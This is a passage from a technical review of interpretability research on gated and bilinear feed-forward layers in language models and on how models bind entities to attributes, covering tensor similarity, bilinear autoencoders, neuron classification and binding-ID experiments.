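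For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue, the pattern a product leaves. But the paper interprets them as a contrast between two detectors. For the digit 6, the positive branch responded to sharp strokes typical of a 6, while the negative branch responded to vague shapes resembling a 6. Subtracting the negative branch's response from the positive one's would help reject digits that only look like a 6. The eigenvectors here have clear meanings themselves, so reading them as two detectors seems more natural than reading them as a product, unlike in the negation circuit.

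In a later paper on stacked bilinear layers (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and two co-authors introduced a procedure that avoids building the whole tree by going through a deep network one layer at a time. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use it to calculate tensor similarity, the cosine between two networks' symmetrised tables of weights. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, and shuffling hidden units or swapping W and V doesn't change it.

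Besides the modular-addition network described earlier, they applied the measure to a classifier of house-number photographs, which they trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so for 96% of such images, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between training snapshots that were both from before it or both from after it, and subtracted the average similarity between snapshots from before and after. The difference was 0.09 when they compared outputs on ordinary images, 0.24 for tensor similarity, and 0.43 for tensor similarity restricted to the output for 9.

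They also followed a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention through 101 snapshots of its training on text. Tensor similarity revealed distinct phases with sharp transitions that other measures did not clearly separate. They say their experiments give stronger evidence that the measure detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible.

A researcher could use tensor similarity to test for binding directly. They would write down the table for an ideal role-filler product, using role and filler directions from labelled sentences, and compare it with the table of a trained layer. They would have to restrict the comparison to the relevant inputs and outputs, because binding might be only a small part of what the layer does. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared trained networks with one another, not with a binding operation.

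### Products in the autoencoder

Models with SwiGLU layers have no exact interaction matrix, but researchers can still use a bilinear network to analyse their activations. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained autoencoders in which each feature is a product of two learned directions, (l·x)(r·x). These autoencoders reconstruct all the pairwise products of the coordinates of the activation vector x, rather than x itself as an ordinary sparse autoencoder does. Dooms and Gauderis applied them to layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

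The autoencoder, not the language model, computes these products. If a feature responds to two directions together, its product captures a pattern in the activations. Qwen's feed-forward layers may have created that pattern by multiplying the same two directions, or in some other way.

Dooms and Gauderis combined groups of related features and plotted the activations in the three dimensions that mattered most to each group. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. Another group captured the negation of verbs. They consider this a linear concept, meaning that a single direction is largely enough to represent it, although negation would be a natural place to find a role multiplied by many fillers. They inspected about 50 groups, roughly half of which had some structure beyond simple directions, and displayed the most interesting ones.

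Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, moved from products to squares. They note that a product of two directions is always a signed sum of two squares, the same fact that produces the eigenvalue pair. They then compared three kinds of feature on Qwen 3.5, a newer model, in its version with 0.8 billion parameters:

- atomic features, each a single squared projection;
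- composite features, each a weighted sum of a few squared projections from a shared pool;
- quadratic features, with no limit on the number of squares.

Quadratic features reconstructed the activations best, followed by composite and then atomic ones. We would expect this ranking if products of two different directions were common, because atomic features, unlike composite ones, cannot represent them. We would equally expect it from circles, spheres and clusters, which also need several squares, so the ranking is not specific evidence for products.

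The paper describes a difference of two squares, p² − q², as a detector for one direction without the other. The same expression equals (p + q)(p − q), so it can also be described as a product. Both descriptions are correct, and the autoencoder provides no reason to prefer one.

Some of the paper's hand-picked examples do resemble roles. One composite feature separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. The word's function differs between these uses, much as "dog" can be an agent or a patient. For such a role to be reused across words, the same direction would also have to separate times from places after "on" and "at", which the paper does not examine.

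The individual features are also unstable. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity shared 15–50% of their features, although their overall subspaces matched by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. A direction that looks like a role in one autoencoder may be absent from another, even if both describe the activations equally well. Dooms and colleagues leave to future work causal experiments, such as removing a feature and observing the effect on the model.

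### How much anyone has looked

There is little other work to draw on. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, the August 2026 survey, describes interpretability as the least developed use of tensor methods in language models after tokenization. It counts only three substantive studies, including Pearce and colleagues' work on bilinear layers, though it leaves out the bilinear autoencoders and tensor similarity.

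TensorLens rewrites an entire transformer as one large operator that changes with the input. The operator describes how positions affect each other across the whole model, but it doesn't provide a fixed interaction matrix that we could search for roles.

The third, PolySAE, is closer to binding. It adds products of two and three features to the part of a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations. A purely additive autoencoder cannot distinguish a compound concept from the presence of its parts, for the same reason that a sum of word vectors loses the grouping. On GPT-2 small, the added terms required about 3% more parameters. Like the bilinear autoencoders, PolySAE describes a model's activations, not the products its feed-forward layers compute.

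None of these studies tested directly for role and filler directions. Such a test would start from sentences with labelled roles, look for a direction that a bilinear layer multiplies with many different fillers, and check whether a later layer uses that direction to recover the filler. The negation circuit comes closest, with good evidence of separate reading and some evidence of reuse, but its filler is a single number.

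## What do gated neurons in large language models multiply, and is binding done elsewhere?

Gated neurons in large language models mostly multiply two nearly orthogonal directions, but in several neurons that researchers have examined closely, both directions represent the same concept. Experiments on how models track who has which attribute suggest other mechanisms, mainly vector addition and retrieval by attention heads. None of these experiments changed the gated product itself, so they don't show whether it contributes.

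### What a gated neuron reads and writes

Each neuron, or hidden unit, in a SwiGLU or GEGLU layer has three weight vectors. The gate and up vectors read from the residual stream. The neuron's activation multiplies the output vector, its column of D, and the result is added to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze classified the feed-forward neurons of 12 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, by the cosines between these vectors.

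Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes by whether a neuron writes a direction that it also reads. They count two vectors as similar if their cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but it reverses the sign of the gate–output cosine. Only the size of that cosine matters, while both the size and sign of the up–output cosine matter. The last column is calculated from their counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 gated neurons.

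| Class | Up–output cosine | Gate–output cosine (size) | Effect on the residual stream | Share in OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens the up direction if the gate is open | 34.7% |
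| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens the up direction if the gate is open | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the up value | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | below 0.5 | writes a direction that it does not read | 54.6% |

The mix of neuron types varies by layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, 75% of neurons have orthogonal output, but only about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the model's other neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, the few neurons without orthogonal output are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In Yi-6B's unusual first layer, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. That share then falls almost to zero, before rising to about 25% in each of layers 11 to 17, out of 32. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons are most common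 in layer 9 of 16, at 17%.

In all 12 models, the median up–output cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They had not yet tested this by switching neurons off. The 0.5 threshold also divides a continuum, and many neurons classed as orthogonal lean towards enrichment without reaching it.

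### Which classes could hold a role-filler product

Exact binding in the style of multiply-add-permute (MAP) could produce neurons in any of the three largest classes. Suppose that the role and the filler occupy separate halves of the residual stream, and that each neuron multiplies one coordinate of the role by the matching coordinate of the filler. With the gate reading the role, the neuron's class depends only on where D writes the product:

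- to the filler's coordinate: conditional enrichment;
- to the role's coordinate: proportional change;
- to an unused coordinate: orthogonal output.

The definition of binding does not specify where the product should go, so the classes narrow the search very little. They rule out only neurons whose gate and up vectors lie along the same line, because these neurons square a single projection. Such neurons are rare, since outside the orthogonal class, only 0.7% of OLMo-7B's neurons have a gate–up cosine above 0.5 in absolute value.

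The ratio of conditional enrichment neurons to proportional change neurons is more informative. In a bilinear layer, swapping a neuron's gate and up vectors would turn the first kind into the second without changing the output. In OLMo-7B, conditional enrichment neurons are five times as common, so a neuron that writes back a direction it reads usually reads it through the up projection. This suits a filler whose coordinates have meaningful signs, because Swish suppresses negative values in the gate, but it also suits any other signed quantity.

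One proportional change neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B illustrates such a product. Gerstner and Schütze interpreted its vectors by comparing them with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word. The output and gate vectors both point away from "when", so the gate opens if the model is not already predicting "when". The up value is positive for "when" and negative for words such as "timing" and "dates".

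Suppose the gate value is 3 and the up value is −2. Swish(3) is 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7. The neuron's output vector points away from "when", so this negative activation makes "when" more likely, whereas an up value of +2 would make it less likely. In a sample of 20 million tokens, the neuron's strongest negative activation, −6.14, came after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text continued with "as soon as".

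The neuron combines a condition with a signed quantity, as the negation circuit in Pearce and colleagues' small bilinear model does. As in that circuit, the output does not preserve which word supplied the value, because "timing" and "dates" push it along the same line. A group of neurons with a shared gate direction could preserve this information, but Gerstner and Schütze leave how neurons work together to future work.

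### Two checks for one concept

The gate and up vectors of a neuron in layer 29 of the same model both respond to expressions of place, although the neuron looks like a better candidate for binding. The two vectors have a cosine of −0.03, and the neuron's output vector falls in the orthogonal class. The words closest to the gate vector include "here" and "therein", and those closest to the up vector include "here" and "in". The neuron promotes "there", most strongly after "here or".

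In what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, two quite different reading vectors test for a single concept. Their geometric example uses the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept (1, 1). A neuron that read only one of them would respond to half of the plane. Requiring both values to be positive reduces this to a quarter, which makes detection more precise.

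The gate's nonlinearity helps a neuron distinguish a concept from its opposite. A bilinear unit would respond equally strongly to both, since two negative values have a positive product. In a SwiGLU unit, gate and up values of 3 give an output of 8.57, while values of −3 give 0.43.

Near-orthogonal gate and up vectors are therefore weak evidence that one reads a role and the other a filler, because random vectors are also nearly orthogonal. At OLMo-7B's width of 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors typically has an absolute value of about 0.016. A concept's self-interaction is a better criterion, because it is zero for a role or filler that only one of the two vectors reads. If the gate and up vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, a double-checked concept of length 1 midway between them has a self-interaction of 0.5, the largest possible value.

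Some neurons are double checkers even though their weight vectors are not close to orthogonal. One in layer 28 promotes "well" after "Oh". Its gate–up cosine is 0.48, its gate–output cosine is 0.41 and its up–output cosine is 0.60. It is classed as a conditional enrichment neuron, but a threshold of 0.4 would have made it a plain enrichment neuron. So the gate of a neuron classed as "conditional" does not necessarily read a separate condition.

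It is unclear how common double checking is. Gerstner and Schütze chose their six main examples from the last layers because they expected neurons there to be interpretable. Their less systematic examples include a layer-4 neuron that activates on "Ireland" and has "Ireland" among the top words for all three of its vectors.

### Several concepts in one gate vector

A single gate vector can also mix unrelated concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate them with a method called ROTATE. They score every word in the vocabulary by its match with a weight vector and measure the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis.

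ROTATE starts from one weight vector and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It then masks the words that stand out and searches again, 50 times per vector in the main experiments. Each direction it finds is called a vocabulary channel.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels by having a language model describe each one and write texts that did or did not match the description. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Channels from the gate vectors scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on average, depending on the model and layer. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.33 to 0.49, and a random baseline scored 0.17 to 0.25. Removing one channel from a weight vector selectively weakened the corresponding part of the neuron's behavior.

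If a gate vector contains five concepts and the up vector five others, the neuron computes 25 products at once. A role might then be one channel that recurs in the gate vectors of many neurons, while their up vectors read different parts of the filler. Looking for this pattern would require decomposing both vectors into channels. Avrahamy and colleagues say that ROTATE applies equally to up vectors, but in their experiments they decompose only gate and output vectors. They chose the gate because its values after the nonlinearity are mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis.

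### Binding by adding a tag

The best-known account of binding in language models uses addition rather than multiplication. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lived. They propose that the model adds a tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors for Alice and France, and a different tag to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Alice, it finds the country with the matching tag.

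An attribute a in pair k has the vector f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the attribute and b(k) the tag. People have their own tags, which correspond to the attributes' tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then swapped the tags by adding this difference at one position and subtracting it at the other. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the originally correct answer.

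| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, with random directions | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping either set of tags reverses the pairing almost completely, and swapping both restores it. Random vectors of the same length have no effect.

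An elementwise product would not naturally give this result. If the vector for a country were f(a) ⊙ b(k), changing its tag from b(0) to b(1) would require adding f(a) ⊙ (b(1) − b(0)), which is different for every country. The average of this difference over many countries would be μ ⊙ (b(1) − b(0)), where μ is the average of f(a), and adding it would retag only the part of the vector that all countries share. With additive tags, the same difference works for every country. The swap alone isn't conclusive, because a product could still look additive if the shared part were large.

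The tags transfer between tasks, which is harder to explain if binding is a product. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, and accuracy fell to 0.30, about chance. Restoring tags estimated from the same task raised it to 0.88, and using tags estimated from sentences about colored shapes raised it to 0.71. If binding were a product, this transfer would require the average shape vector to resemble the average country vector, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

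Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Pythia, unlike LLaMA, has no gated feed-forward layers, so the mechanism does not depend on gating.

Defenders of the elementwise account can reply that this task hardly needs a product, because each token position holds one item and one tag, and addition is enough for a single pair. The experiments also test how the activations store the pairing, not how the model computed it, so a gated layer might have helped to produce the tags, although a tag that is the same for every filler is not itself a role-filler product.

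Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception, which they call direct binding. They gave tulu-13b, a fine-tuned model, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced only the activations at the last token of "Negative" and the whitespace after it with those from a text in which the labels were swapped, and this changed the answer almost completely. These activations evidently contain both the option and its label. They are therefore a more promising place to look for a product, although the experiment does not show which operation combined the two.

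Later work has also found tags and shifts of this kind. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and intervening in it affects binding. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies longer texts and reports that translation vectors, which are again added, relate representations from different contexts.

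### Retrieving the right item

Tags based on order become unreliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all of which have gated layers. One of their examples pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

They replaced the vector at the final position with one from a second text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The answer that results shows which kind of information the vector contained:

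- a positional pointer to the second pair gives "jam";
- a lexical pointer to Ann's partner gives "ale";
- a reflexive pointer to the answer itself gives "pie".

All three mechanisms contributed. In lists of 20 groups, the positional one dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behavior in the middle, where the other two had more influence. A model combining all three predicted the distribution of next words with 95% agreement.

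The lexical mechanism is closest to unbinding, because it uses one member of a pair to recover the other. An attention head could do this by finding the position where "ale" is stored with information about Ann. Patching the whole residual stream cannot show whether a feed-forward layer prepared that position.

Other studies trace the retrieval to particular attention heads. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which three boxes contain three objects and two boxes then swap contents. They found that information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence to the end of the prompt. There the models determine which original box to look up, then retrieve the object from its first mention, without rewriting the whole scene after the swap.

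In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. Oh and Demberg replaced only the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a text that listed the boxes in a different order, so the answer was at a different position. The score of the object at that position in the original text rose by 6.79. When the replacement pattern came from a text with different objects but the boxes in the same order, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select where to read rather than carry the object.

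*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an earlier circuit in LLaMA-7B, also made up of heads that detect the right position, pass it on and fetch the object.

These results fit Dhayalkar's proposal that binding happens in attention, where matching a query with keys acts as a soft form of unbinding. The proposal explains how information moves between token positions, which elementwise products in feed-forward layers cannot explain. Under this proposal, attention approximates unbinding well only if the keys are nearly orthogonal and each query selects few positions. Otherwise, fillers interfere with one another and retrieval should fail.

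The evidence that attention alone does the binding is weaker than the head counts suggest. Oh and Demberg considered only attention heads for their circuit, so their search could not have found a contribution from feed-forward layers. A head can match a query with a key only if earlier layers have put the right information at both positions, and gated layers may help put it there.

### Binding by a matrix

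A third account represents roles as matrices. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024), binding an item c to a role means multiplying it by a matrix M. The sum Mc₁ + c₂ records which of the two items came first, much like the slots Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Knittel and colleagues interpret attention's query, key and value matrices as unbinding, and its output matrix as binding. The model they study, GPT-2 small, has no gated layers.

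Their evidence comes mostly from the weights. Matrix binding works best if M is close to orthogonal, and the products MᵀM for the attention and feed-forward output matrices were close to diagonal. But large random matrices have the same property. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the cosine between two random columns is typically about 0.04.

Knittel and colleagues also tried to reconstruct neurons' input weights from plain sums of other vectors in the model. For more than 80% of neurons in the first layer, such a sum reached a cosine of at least 0.5 with the actual weights. One neuron matched "remarked", "commented", "complained", "said" and other words with a cosine of 0.63. In the middle layers, 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3. This supports bundling, since the weights resemble sums of recognisable vectors, but it does not show that a matrix acts as a role or that a later layer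 undoes it.

The matrix account explains how a model without gates can keep order and slots apart with no products in its feed-forward layers. The two accounts overlap because, with the role held fixed, a bilinear layer also multiplies the filler by a matrix, D diag(Wr) V. This matrix changes with the role in the input, whereas a head's output matrix is the same for every input, so a gated layer could apply many different bindings with one set of weights. This is only a possible advantage so far, because Knittel and colleagues did not compare gated and ungated models.

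### Two entities at one position

The elementwise account should have its clearest advantage when one vector must hold several role-filler pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this case in *Slot Machines*, mainly in Qwen3-32B, by training classifiers to read characters' traits from the residual stream. They found that the vectors at one character's tokens also contain the previous character's traits. The current and previous characters occupy separate, largely orthogonal slots.

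The slots need no elementwise product, because the choice of slot already records which character has the trait. They also differ from a simple matrix scheme in which the second slot is a rotated copy of the first. A rotation would preserve the pattern of similarities between traits, but the correlation between the two slots' patterns was only 0.34.

Bogdan and Lindsey then asked Qwen whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. None did. At one character's trait word, they changed the slot for the previous character so that it conflicted with the current one. Making this change in the input to the feed-forward layers made Qwen more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. Changing the keys and values that attention reads from the same word did not have this effect.

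Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing gated layers during a binding task. It shows that feed-forward layers combine information about two entities, and since Qwen3 uses SwiGLU, multiplying one slot by the other would be a natural way to combine it. But the experiment changed the whole input to those layers, which feeds both projections, so it did not test them separately. The measured result, "conflict" or "no conflict", is also more like a conjunction than a bound pair, because the output need not preserve either trait.

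The slot for the previous character had little effect on direct questions. When the model had to name the tall character, changing the activations at that character's own tokens changed the answer, but changing the copy at the next character's tokens did not. The classifier could read the information from that copy, but the model did not use it for this question.

Sentences that bind one word in two ways were harder still. After "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at completing statements about who prepares or consumes what. Larger open models also made frequent errors, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the combined sentences.

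This is evidence against elementwise binding as a general-purpose mechanism in the open models. A random MAP vector with 4,096 coordinates can hold 64 pairs almost without error, so two pairs should be easy. The models may still bind this way for more familiar sentences, or have trouble with the grammar before any binding. They do better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which suggests that the crowded position is a large part of the problem.

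### Binding without attention or gates

Neither attention nor gating is necessary for binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The pairings were new in each sequence, so the networks could not memorise them.

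One network was a transformer built like GPT-2, and the other was a plain multilayer network that received the whole sequence at once. Both used ungated GELU layers. Changing the binding IDs switched the answer 100% of the time in both networks. The training data mattered more than the architecture. The switch succeeded only 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words, and 44% of the time when each word appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training and the test reversed these roles.

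Li and Webb leave open how the network without attention does this. It could still multiply without a gate, because GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is approximately 0.8z² for small values. Two ungated units can therefore act much like one squared unit, and four can approximate a product in the same way as squared ReLU units.

A gated layer computes the product more directly, but finding binding in an ungated network doesn't show that the network never multiplies.

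### The missing intervention

None of these studies changed the product of gate and up values during an entity-binding task, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Such an experiment could use Feng and Steinhardt's sentences about Alice and Bob. The experimenter would replace the gate values at "France" in every layer with those from a text in which France belongs to the second person, and leave the up values unchanged. The new gate values at "Thailand" would come from a text in which Thailand belongs to the first person.

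If the gates read the pairing and the up projections read the country, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Replacing only the up values with those for a different country should change the city but not the pairing. If attention supplies the tags and the feed-forward layers only re-encode them, changing the gates should have much less effect than changing the output of the attention layers.
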